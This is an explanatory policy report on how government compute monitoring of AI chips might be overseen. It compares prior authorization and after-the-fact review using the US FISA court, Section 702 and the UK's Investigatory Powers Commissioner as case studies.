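# Prior authorization and after-the-fact review in the oversight of compute monitoring

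## What compute monitoring collects and who could check it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. In compute monitoring, governments collect information about who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are and how heavily their owners use them. Governments want this information mainly to enforce export controls, which restrict sales of the best chips to certain countries, and to see which organisations could build the most capable AI systems. In the United States the job falls largely to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips.

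Monitoring gives an agency information about the work of private companies, which the agency can misuse or handle carelessly. An independent body can guard against this before the agency acts, as a surveillance court does when it rules on a wiretap, or afterwards, as a review board does when it examines a programme already running. The existing bodies developed to oversee surveillance of phone calls and email, so anyone who wants to use them as a model for overseeing the monitoring of AI chips has to show that the model is suitable.

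### Chips and clouds

AI chips are high-end data-centre processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs the majority. A leading AI model needs thousands of them working together. A data centre of that size is so expensive that many developers instead rent time on chips owned by a cloud provider. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and smaller firms that specialise in renting out GPUs are called neoclouds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that the most advanced AI research happens at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them. Hyperscalers therefore sometimes keep the usage records for their own AI work.

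Chips are easier to track than any other input to AI. Data and algorithms are files, which anyone can copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute differs in four ways: large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, the quantity of chips and their output can be measured, and very few companies can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips as of 2023.

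Chips are easy to trace when they leave the factory and harder to trace after that. Some customers buy from NVIDIA directly, others from server builders, and others from resellers who bought from distributors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that there are few big distributors but many small resellers. They also note that the export paperwork BIS already holds shows cumulative past shipments, but not which chips are in a given building today.

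### Three kinds of data

Ownership and location data are the simplest, consisting of a serial number, an owner and an address. Sales documents contain some of this. A chip registry would collect it in one government record of individual chips, with their owners, users and locations. Officials can then check the address, and the method that has drawn most attention is to measure how long the chip takes to respond. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. For a reply after 10 milliseconds, that limit is about 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because either distance or a bad connection may have caused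 the delay.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as not invasive, because nobody has to enter a building or see a customer's files. But an agency learns nothing from it about chips in a crate or a warehouse, and an evader could use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.

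Cloud providers hold most of the data on who their customers are and how much compute they use, because they need it for billing. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, an operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of which type, at what times, and how much internet traffic passes through, all without looking inside the customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers total such records for each customer and report the totals twice a year. They also propose that chip sellers collect the names of a buyer's owners, directors and senior executives in high-risk cases.

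The third kind is the content of the work, meaning the customer's code, the training data, and the model weights. The weights are the numbers a model has learned and the main thing a thief would want. Heim, Fist and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably tell what type of job a customer was running and how much compute it consumed, but would need direct access to code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Engineers are working on hardware that would let a developer prove such facts without revealing the files, but Ansari classes it as still needing research before regulators could rely on it.

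Measurements of how a chip is used can sometimes reveal the content it processes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. From these readings alone, without seeing code, data or weights, their software could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% with an outside power probe on a single chip, and they cite attacks in which physical signals revealed model weights and users' text. Coarse readings therefore protect the customer in a way that very fine ones may not, and how often a sensor takes a reading partly determines how much an agency can learn.

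### What works in 2026

Ansari sorted 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods by readiness. Cloud billing records are usable now. Chip registries and methods that locate chips by response delay need engineering work but no new science. Tamper-resistant meters on the chip itself, which would count operations without relying on the owner's honesty, are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The American, European and British approaches that Ansari surveyed all relied on figures that companies report about themselves.

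The nearest thing to a working location system is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a small program that customers install on their servers. It sends NVIDIA an inventory of chips by site, along with their power use, temperature and level of activity. The company describes the program as read-only and limited to machine data, and has published its code so that customers can check. On the two newest chip generations, the program also confirms cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

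When NVIDIA presented the service in December 2025, it was optional, and the company stressed that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Bloomberg described the new programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. A government that wants chip locations may soon be able to rely more on requesting this data than on building its own system to collect it.

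### Four stages of government action

The first step is creating a registry. Suppose BIS required every seller of high-end chips to report each chip's serial number, its buyer and the address where it will run. That single decision would cover every owner, including those nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

Reading records is narrower. For example, an official might ask a cloud provider how many hours of chip time a particular biotechnology start-up has bought since January, and who owns the start-up. An agency might make such requests every week, and each one concerns a specific person or company that could object to it.

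Changes to the telemetry rule are easy to overlook. Telemetry is data that chips or data centres report automatically, such as location checks or hours of use. The telemetry rule sets which data the government collects, how often, about whom and above what threshold. An agency might move location checks from once a month to once an hour, or lower the reporting threshold from 10,000 chips to 500. Many more firms may then be monitored, even though the agency has created no new registry and named no new suspect. In under a year, NVIDIA decided on its own to make its optional tool compulsory for a whole class of customers, and a government could change its rules with as little formality.

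Enforcement is action against a violator. For example, if an inspector finds empty racks where the registry lists 2,000 chips, the agency might order suppliers to stop serving the owner. If the inspector went to the wrong building, the owner may lose its customers before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Before, after, and what else varies

Prior authorization, or *ex ante* approval, requires a body independent of the requesting agency to approve an action before the agency takes it. After-the-fact review, or *ex post* review, is independent examination of an action, programme or law once it is in operation. This review can still change what happens next, because the activity may well be continuing.

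Writers on AI policy use the terms *ex ante* and *ex post* for a different question, whether the state should control AI developers before or after they cause harm. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield favour *ex ante* control where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. It is reasonable to apply their test to the monitoring agency too, because an agency can correct a wrong figure in a usage report but cannot recover leaked model weights. For oversight of the regulator itself, they recommend a mixture that includes public consultation on rules, internal inspectors, court review and published reports, but they do not settle when each check should apply.

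Arguments about oversight often confuse four separate choices: timing, binding power, scope, and whether the affected party is heard. Binding power is whether the overseer can stop or undo an action or can only recommend that it stop. A legislature could give a late reviewer the power to order an agency to delete data, or limit an early one to an opinion, although people tend to assume that early checks bind and late ones advise. In scope, some overseers rule on a single target, while others give programme approval, one prior decision that covers a whole collection programme and its rules. Only the government speaks in a one-sided hearing, while pre-compliance review lets the holder of the records contest a demand in front of a neutral decision-maker before having to obey it.

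Five existing systems of oversight combine these features differently:

| Overseer | When it checks | Binding power | Scope | Hearing for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Before | Yes | Single targets and whole programmes | Rarely |
| UK judicial commissioners | Before, except in urgent cases | Yes | Single warrants, some for bulk collection | No |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Mostly after | No | Whole programmes | Yes, from the public and outside experts |
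| Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | After | No | Whole laws | Yes, through public submissions |
| Dutch intelligence supervisors | One committee before, another during and after | Yes before, and in some operations during | Mostly single operations | Not before approval, but people can complain later |

In this small group, the overseers that regularly hear outsiders are the ones that cannot bind the government. Secrecy explains much of this. Warning a suspected spy about a wiretap would defeat its purpose, so a judge who rules beforehand hears only the government's side. Compute monitoring does not always have this problem. A cloud provider that receives a demand for records could argue against it before a judge, even if the demand must be kept secret from the customer.

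### How compute data differ from phone and email data

Compute monitoring mostly concerns companies, whereas phone and email surveillance touches the private lives of very large numbers of people. Heim, Fist and colleagues had in mind the few customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An overseer could review each of these cases separately, which would be unworkable for a programme that collects millions of messages. The companies can also afford lawyers, and they lose a great deal of money if an approval arrives late or an agency wrongly cuts them off.

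The companies being monitored most fear exposure of their trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing compute, along with threats to personal privacy. Even totals can be sensitive, because a competitor who learned that a rival had tripled its chip use in March could guess that a new model was on the way.

The contrast with phone data is weaker for smaller customers. University researchers and small firms also rent from clouds, and records of what they rent and when give some indication of what they are working on. Avellar and Grunewald give unusually high compute use by a biological research lab as an example of a warning sign. The example is sensible, but it means that some of the people under scrutiny will be scientists doing ordinary work. The checks on buyers also collect the names of individuals. If an agency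 obtained the content of a chatbot company's computing, it could read users' conversations, and compute data would then be much like email.

The number of small users in the records depends largely on the threshold. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield think that identity checks confined to direct buyers of large amounts of compute would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That holds as long as the threshold stays high relative to ordinary use. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold that covers only a few very large firms today will cover many mid-sized ones later. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the thresholds for their end-use checks to be reassessed periodically or tied to the amount of compute the world produces each year.

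## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It requires a judge's approval before most wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence inside the United States. The court approves surveillance of individual targets, which resembles approving a request to read one company's cloud records. It also approves whole collection programmes, which is closer to approving a chip registry. Investigators have since reviewed some approvals of each kind, so there is evidence about what the judges caught and missed.

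### Who takes part

The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts. A three-judge Court of Review hears appeals, and the Supreme Court can review its decisions. In an ordinary case, the court hears only from the government. The target does not know about the application and usually never finds out, because the government has to tell people only when it plans to use the results in a legal proceeding against them. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave such notice.

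The judges can appoint outside advisers (*amici curiae*, or friends of the court) with expertise in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. A judge must normally appoint at least one when an application raises a new or significant legal question. Since 2024, judges have also had to appoint at least one for the yearly approval of surveillance under Section 702, unless they find that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court and the Court of Review made seven appointments in 2024, a year with 352 applications. Amici can challenge the government's reading of the law, but they have no client who could tell them whether the government's facts are right.

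The court comes closest to pre-compliance review in its handling of Section 702 demands to phone and internet companies. A company that receives a demand can contest it before the court, and the government can ask the court to enforce the demand and hold the company in contempt, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

### One application, step by step

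Suppose the FBI suspects that an American engineer is passing chip designs to a foreign intelligence service, and wants to read her email. Agents collect the facts, and Justice Department lawyers write the application. It has to identify the engineer, describe the information the FBI wants, state how long the surveillance will last, and propose rules limiting what the FBI collects and keeps about Americans. An official swears to the facts that suggest the engineer is a foreign agent and that connect her to the email account.

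Since 2001, the FBI has had its own accuracy rules, called the Woods Procedures. The agent must keep a file containing a document to support each factual statement in the application. The Attorney General then approves the application. The judge does not normally see the file.

The government sends the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's staff lawyers read the draft and raise questions, such as why the FBI thinks an account belongs to the target or whether a listed meeting has an innocent explanation. The government can answer with more facts, narrow its request or drop it. If it proceeds, it then files a signed final version.

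The judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that she uses the account. The judge can sign the proposed order, change it, grant it in part or refuse it. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the same judge generally handles any extension. In an emergency, surveillance can begin before the application reaches the court.

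### Approving a whole programme

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, covers foreigners outside the United States who use American phone, email and cloud companies. No judge approves the individual targets. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the court once a year to approve certifications, which set out the kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect. So far the court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade.

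Each certification comes with three sets of rules. Targeting rules require analysts to record why they believe a person is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful information. Data-handling rules, called minimization procedures, limit how long the agencies keep what they collect and who they share it with. Querying rules cover searches of data the agencies already hold. These rules matter to Americans because a foreign target's inbox can include their messages, which an agent can find by searching for an American's name. An FBI agent must write down the reason for such a search and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it.

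The court checks whether the rules comply with FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It also reviews how well the agencies followed the previous year's rules, since they must report every violation they identify. If it is not satisfied, it can limit or end the surveillance.

The drug-trade certification shows prior authorization working. The court refused to approve it on 20 February 2025 because two agencies had not explicitly included a FISA requirement in their data-handling and querying rules. Under that requirement, agencies may treat information about an American as foreign intelligence only when the information is necessary to national security or foreign affairs, a stricter standard than for foreigners. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version on 9 April, before anyone had collected data under the certification.

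ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, while individual court orders covered 606. A judge could not have examined each Section 702 target. The court can find an omission in a set of rules, but it depends on the agencies to tell it whether hundreds of thousands of decisions followed the rules.

### Rubber stamp or repair

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp because it almost never rejects the government's applications. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 it filed 254 final applications for wiretaps and physical searches. Of these, 250 included a wiretap, and the judges allowed at least some surveillance in all 250. They changed the proposed order in eight cases.

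The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts what happened to the drafts, including those that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would refuse them. For the same kinds of surveillance, its figures look quite different:

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
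| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The court did not decide one of the 2024 applications until 2025. The judges altered or refused about 26% of the applications they decided in 2024 and 39% of those they decided in 2025. The gap between the two counting methods is widest for business records, the category closest to cloud billing data. The government made three applications for business records in 2025. The Justice Department counted none of them as modified by the court, while the court system counted all three as modified.

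The Justice Department says that the higher figures reflect "robust interaction" between the government and the court. That is a fair reading, and the figures may even understate that interaction, because a draft that the government improves by adding facts still counts as granted. But "modified" covers very different changes, from striking out part of a request to only requiring an extra report. Judges also sometimes refuse requests outright. In January 2025, a judge rejected an FBI request to use a secret surveillance technique because the Bureau had not shown that foreign agents used every place it wanted to monitor.

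The rubber-stamp charge looks too strong, because a judge who sends back a quarter or more of all requests is reading them. Both counts, however, cover only how the judges responded to what the government told them. The court's record on whether that information was true is much worse.

### The phone-records programme in 2009

From May 2006 the court ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a daily copy of their call records. The records listed the numbers on each call and its time and length, but not names or what was said. Almost all of them belonged to people who were not suspected of anything. The judges allowed the collection on the condition that analysts searched the records only with numbers for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism.

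On 15 January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had broken this condition since the programme began. The agency kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a computer compared the list with new call records every day. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list that January, only 1,935 had met the suspicion standard. On 28 January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded to know which officials had known about the practice and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. In reply, the U.S. government (2009) admitted that the NSA had misdescribed the list to the court and had no authority to use it in this way. It asked the judges to leave their order unchanged because the problems were being fixed.

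Judge Reggie Walton refused, and his order of 2 March for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) describes how the mistake lasted so long. Some NSA staff had apparently thought that the condition applied only to records already in the agency's archive. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". In August 2006 the NSA had assured the court that it had vetted all 3,980 numbers then on the list, and later reports repeated this assurance. The agency explained that no single person had understood the whole system.

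In another violation, 31 analysts searched the records over five days in April 2008 with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked, without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers that winter. Walton concluded that the rules had "never functioned effectively" and that the court no longer trusted the government to follow them.

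He let the collection continue but took away the NSA's power to choose which numbers to search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), which followed on 5 March, required the agency to file a motion for each number, set out the facts behind its suspicion and wait for permission. The only exception for intelligence searches was an imminent threat to human life, when the NSA could search first and explain itself to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, the agency had to review its whole system and prove that its technical fixes worked. The director of the FBI had to swear to the programme's value.

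The change slowed searches, because an analyst with a fresh lead now had to wait for a court filing, and judges took over work that NSA supervisors had done. The country probably didn't lose much intelligence, though the amount is hard to say. In almost three years the programme had produced 275 reports for the FBI, or about eight a month, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that resulted from them. Urgent searches could still go ahead without waiting. The gain in privacy was also limited, because the phone companies kept handing over everyone's records.

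The end-to-end review found more violations. On 30 April, the NSA told the Justice Department that analysts were still searching and storing records in breach of the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. After the agency filed the results of its review, the court let it approve its own search numbers again on 3 September 2009, ending six months of query-by-query approval. The court restored query-by-query approval in February 2014 at the government's request, after the leaks by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and a critical report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the following year.

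Walton could act quickly because each order expired after about 90 days and the government had to ask the court to renew it. The renewals gave the judges power over the programme but very little information about it, and for more than two and a half years they had renewed the order relying on reports that were wrong.

### Errors in approved applications

The problem in 2009 was how an agency used data after the court had approved its collection. In 2019, investigators found that applications to the court were unreliable.

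The best-known case concerns Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and whom the FBI suspected of working with Russian intelligence. One judge approved surveillance of him in October 2016, and three others each approved a renewal in 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

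The FBI had not told the court that Page had, until 2013, been an approved contact of the CIA, or that he had told the CIA about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source". The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy. Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports when the FBI interviewed him in January 2017, but the FBI did not tell the court about the contradictions. The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but found the agents' explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

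Probably no judge could have discovered this. The inspector general's team already had reason to suspect that something was wrong, and it reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred people. The judges had the application, about a week to consider it, and nobody to argue Page's side.

To find out whether the case was unusual, the inspector general's office picked 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices to compare with their Woods files. The FBI could not find four of the files. In March 2020 the office reported that the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or statements without proper support, with an average of about 20 per application and around 65 in the worst one. The Justice Department and the FBI then reviewed the 29 applications themselves and reported 209 errors to the court, four of which they considered material. By September 2021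 the inspector general had counted more than 400 breaches of the Woods Procedures in the same 29 applications. A wider check of over 7,000 applications found at least 183 with missing or incomplete Woods files.

Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong date. By mid-2020 the FBI had found two material errors, and it said that neither had affected the judges' findings of probable cause. But the auditors only compared each application with its own file, so they could find unsupported statements but not tell whether an agent had left out something important, which was the more serious fault in the Page case.

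Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Every application must now include a certification that it is accurate and complete, along with any information the applicant has that might clear the target. If the FBI relies on press reports, it must identify them and corroborate their contents. Officials can be fired for intentional misconduct before the court. These duties make dishonesty riskier, but detecting it still requires access to the FBI's files.

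### Section 702 in 2026

The court had the same difficulty with searches for Americans' messages. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents search Section 702 data without recording a reason or getting approval. Nobody counted or audited these searches. The department told the court it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

In March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year, in an opinion that is still secret. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on the programme, summarises newspaper reports about the opinion in *FISA Section 702* (2026). According to those reports, the FBI had kept using a similar tool, and the NSA and the CIA also had such tools. The judge objected to the tools but renewed the programme, according to the VPNLab.io editorial team's account of *WIRED*'s reporting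 (2026).

The government says the reforms have worked. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in the year ending November 2023 to 5,518 the following year, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to better technical controls and more cautious staff. The Brennan Center replies that these totals leave out every search made with the filtering tools, so nobody knows the real number. It wants agents to get a court order before reading Americans' messages. The critics have the stronger argument about the 2024 figures, since the Justice Department itself shut down a tool whose searches were missing from the count. For 2025, their case depends on press accounts of an opinion that the public cannot read.

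Congress, meanwhile, let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. It had renewed the law for only two years in 2024, and lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement resisted another extension. In spring 2026 President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Members of both parties helped defeat a last attempt at a temporary extension.

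The surveillance has continued. A transition rule keeps any existing order in force until it expires, so the Congressional Research Service concludes that the government can rely on the March approval for up to a year. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval expires on 17 March 2027. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers feared companies would stop cooperating and go to court, but that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In 2008 the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce a demand the government had issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired. The March 2027 date therefore looks sound, though it rests on what lawmakers and their aides have said about an order that the government has not released.

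The law gives the government 180 days to review important opinions for release. Baratta (2026) pointed out in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for the March opinion passed on 13 September. In October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the opinion illegally and demanded an explanation by 6 November. On 24 November the advocacy group EPIC sued to obtain it. Congress is deciding whether to restore the programme while the public cannot see the court's latest findings about it.

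In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to bring back Section 702, warning that delay would put American lives at risk. The government says more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose adding a renewal to the yearly defence bill without a proper debate. As of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. If the approval expires before Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order from the court for each target.

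## The UK's judicial commissioners

The US surveillance court has no inspectors, so it learned of the errors in its cases from the agencies or from the Justice Department's inspector general. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has both senior judges, who approve surveillance warrants in advance, and inspectors, who visit the agencies afterwards to see what they did. This arrangement ought to help if a judge's main weakness is not knowing whether an application is true.

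### The double lock

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers phone tapping, hacking and bulk data collection by the UK's police and intelligence agencies. Before its main provisions took effect in 2018, a minister could approve an interception warrant alone. The Act also requires approval by a judicial commissioner, who must be a serving or retired senior judge. Officials call this the "double lock". Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), says that overseers abroad treat the British system as a benchmark. Australia's legislation monitor has proposed adopting a version of it.

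Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, wants to read the messages of a man it suspects of planning an attack. Its officers write an application explaining why they need the messages, why a less intrusive method would not work and how they will protect what they collect. They must also include anything they know that weakens their case. The Home Secretary decides whether the warrant is necessary and whether it is proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the intrusion. A judicial commissioner then reviews both conclusions. If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead. When the police want to hack a device, a chief constable makes the initial decision instead of the Home Secretary.

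In an urgent case, the agency can start surveillance before the judge has seen the warrant. The judge then has three working days to review it, and a refusal ends the surveillance. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), 264 of that year's 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 hacking warrants. Judges therefore reviewed almost one in five hacking warrants only after they had been issued.

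The judges also approve notices that order companies to change their systems, a power Apple is disputing. Some intrusive powers still need only a minister's approval. In 2024, ministers alone issued 436 warrants for the intelligence agencies to interfere with property or radio signals, and another 92 for acts abroad.

### How closely the judges look

The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to check whether officials have acted lawfully. People have disagreed about what this means since Parliament debated the bill. Critics, including the campaign group Liberty, feared that judges would check only whether the minister had followed the rules and made a decision that a reasonable minister could make. On that reading, a judge who thought a wiretap unnecessary would still have to approve it if a reasonable minister could think it necessary.

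Defenders of the Act reply that judicial review is more demanding when a decision interferes with a human right such as privacy. Courts then assess for themselves whether the interference is proportionate. The Act also requires commissioners to consider whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the information is especially sensitive. These duties would make little sense if commissioners only had to confirm that the minister's decision was not absurd, so the defenders seem to have the better reading of the law.

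A disagreement with MI5 suggests that the judges examine the details of a request as well as whether the minister's decision was reasonable. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can ask American companies directly for a suspect's data. Some companies hold little more than a contact list, while others hold years of messages, so the intrusion depends heavily on which account the agency picks. MI5 argued that the judge had to consider only whether it was right to target the person. IPCO disagreed and, using its legal power to demand information, required every agency to state the period that each request for stored data would cover. Judges reviewed 3,265 decisions to target people under the agreement in 2024, but MI5 began stating the period only towards the end of that year.

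### Officials for the high-volume requests

Communications data are the who, when, where and how of a call or message, without its content. A detective might ask which numbers a suspect rang, or who pays for an internet connection. Cloud billing records similarly show who rented computing power and when, but not what they ran on it.

The police make far too many of these requests for judges to read, so officials at IPCO decide most of them. An official can approve a request, reject it or return it for more work. The officials take a six-week induction course and have regular practice sessions on real cases. A judge decides a few sensitive kinds of request, such as those to identify a journalist's source.

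| 2024 | Warrants reviewed by judges | Communications data requests decided by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 6,543 | 320,539 |
| Approved | 6,533 | 291,345 |
| Returned for more work or queried | 93 queries, across all the judges' work | 29,129 |
| Refused | 10 | 65 |

The judges also refused three of 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, bringing their total refusals to 13. Most of their 93 queries ended in approval after the agency supplied more information or revised its application.

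The judges refused about one warrant in 650, while the US court altered or refused 39% of the applications it decided in 2025. These figures are not really comparable, because Home Office staff and a minister examine an intelligence warrant before it reaches a British judge, and IPCO's count omits any they reject. The officials' 9% return rate is a closer equivalent of the US figure. They most often returned a request because the applicant had not shown a need for the data, so they are checking more than the paperwork.

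Time limits the judges more than the legal test does. Since October 2024, IPCO has had 13 commissioners who each work 80 days a year, or 1,040 days in total. At 2024's volume, each judge would average more than six warrants per working day, on top of other duties. At that pace, a judge can read an application carefully but cannot investigate it.

For communications data, IPCO aims to decide the most urgent requests within six working hours, the next group by the end of the following working day, and routine ones within six working days. The police approve emergency requests themselves. Between 2019 and April 2024, the share of requests in the six-hour category more than doubled, to 25%. This delayed routine requests, and IPCO found that some forces were misusing the category. After IPCO complained, the share fell to 18% by November.

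The officials received 45% more requests in 2024 (329,098) than in 2020 (226,383), while the government cut IPCO's budget for 2025–26 by about 4%, to £15.31 million. Leveson warned that further cuts could mean slower approvals or fewer and less thorough inspections. Inspections may well suffer first, because detectives waiting for approval will complain sooner than people who do not know that an agency has mishandled their data.

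### Errors and inspections

Approval in advance does not stop ordinary mistakes. Public authorities and telecoms companies made 1,730 reportable errors with communications data in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of all authorisations. Most were slips such as swapping two digits of a phone number, and an official reading the request cannot tell that the number is wrong. IPCO investigated nine potentially serious cases, in which police trying to help someone in crisis went to the wrong address. It did not write to any of the people affected, because it judged that none had suffered significant harm.

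The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors, up from 222 the year before. More than half of the rise was in MI5's use of large personal datasets, where errors went from 43 to 113. IPCO attributes this to stricter auditing by MI5, which found many typing mistakes in the reasons staff had recorded. An agency that looks harder for errors will report more of them, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that it is making more errors.

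IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. In 2023, inspectors discovered that MI5 had arranged for companies to hand over data voluntarily. Under an official code of practice, agencies were not to invite telecoms companies to disclose communications data in this way. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, interpreted the code as MI5 did. Leveson ruled that both had made an error but accepted that the rule was unworkable, and the government dropped it in 2025. A voluntary request never reaches the officials who approve compulsory ones, so an inspector may be the only outsider who notices it. Informal requests to chip makers or cloud providers for help would bypass approval in the same way.

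Inspectors can also insist on seeing documents. After an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO asked for assessments the department had cited in its applications. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, the first time any public authority had denied the Commissioner a document. Leveson formally demanded the assessments from the next Foreign Secretary, who released them that September.

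Because IPCO both approves warrants and inspects their use, it can be accused of reviewing its own decisions. When an inspector finds that a warrant rested on bad information, the judge who approved it works in the same office and answers to the same Commissioner. IPCO brought the two roles closer together in October 2024, when it reorganised the judges' duties so that they could give more support to inspections.

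Inspectors, however, mainly examine what an agency did with its warrant, which the judge could not have known when approving it. Sharing an office also has practical advantages. IPCO is building software that will let a judge flag a doubtful warrant for the inspectors, and a bad inspection can affect the agency's next application. A separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, can also rule that a warrant was unlawful, but only if somebody brings a case, and people under surveillance rarely find out that they are being watched.

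### MI5's stored data

MI5 keeps some of what it collects in a computer system that official documents call only the "technology environment". The law requires MI5 to restrict copies and access, and to delete material it no longer needs. A minister may issue a warrant only if satisfied that these safeguards are in place.

The fullest account of MI5's failures to follow the rules on deleting data is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a ruling on a claim by two campaign groups. The tribunal found serious failures from late 2014. On 18 November that year, an MI5 minute recorded that the agency was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. Eight days later the Interception Commissioner, who could inspect MI5 but did not approve its warrants, visited and concluded that its compliance was good. After-the-fact review therefore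 missed the problem near its start.

MI5 has since accepted that it should have told its overseers in 2016. An internal paper compared much of the system to the "wild west". In December 2016, and again in March 2017, Home Office officials told the Home Secretary that MI5 saw a "red" risk of breaking the law on handling information. Nobody at the Home Office established what the problem was. Officials treated the red rating as a warning about future breaches, although MI5 was already breaking the rules.

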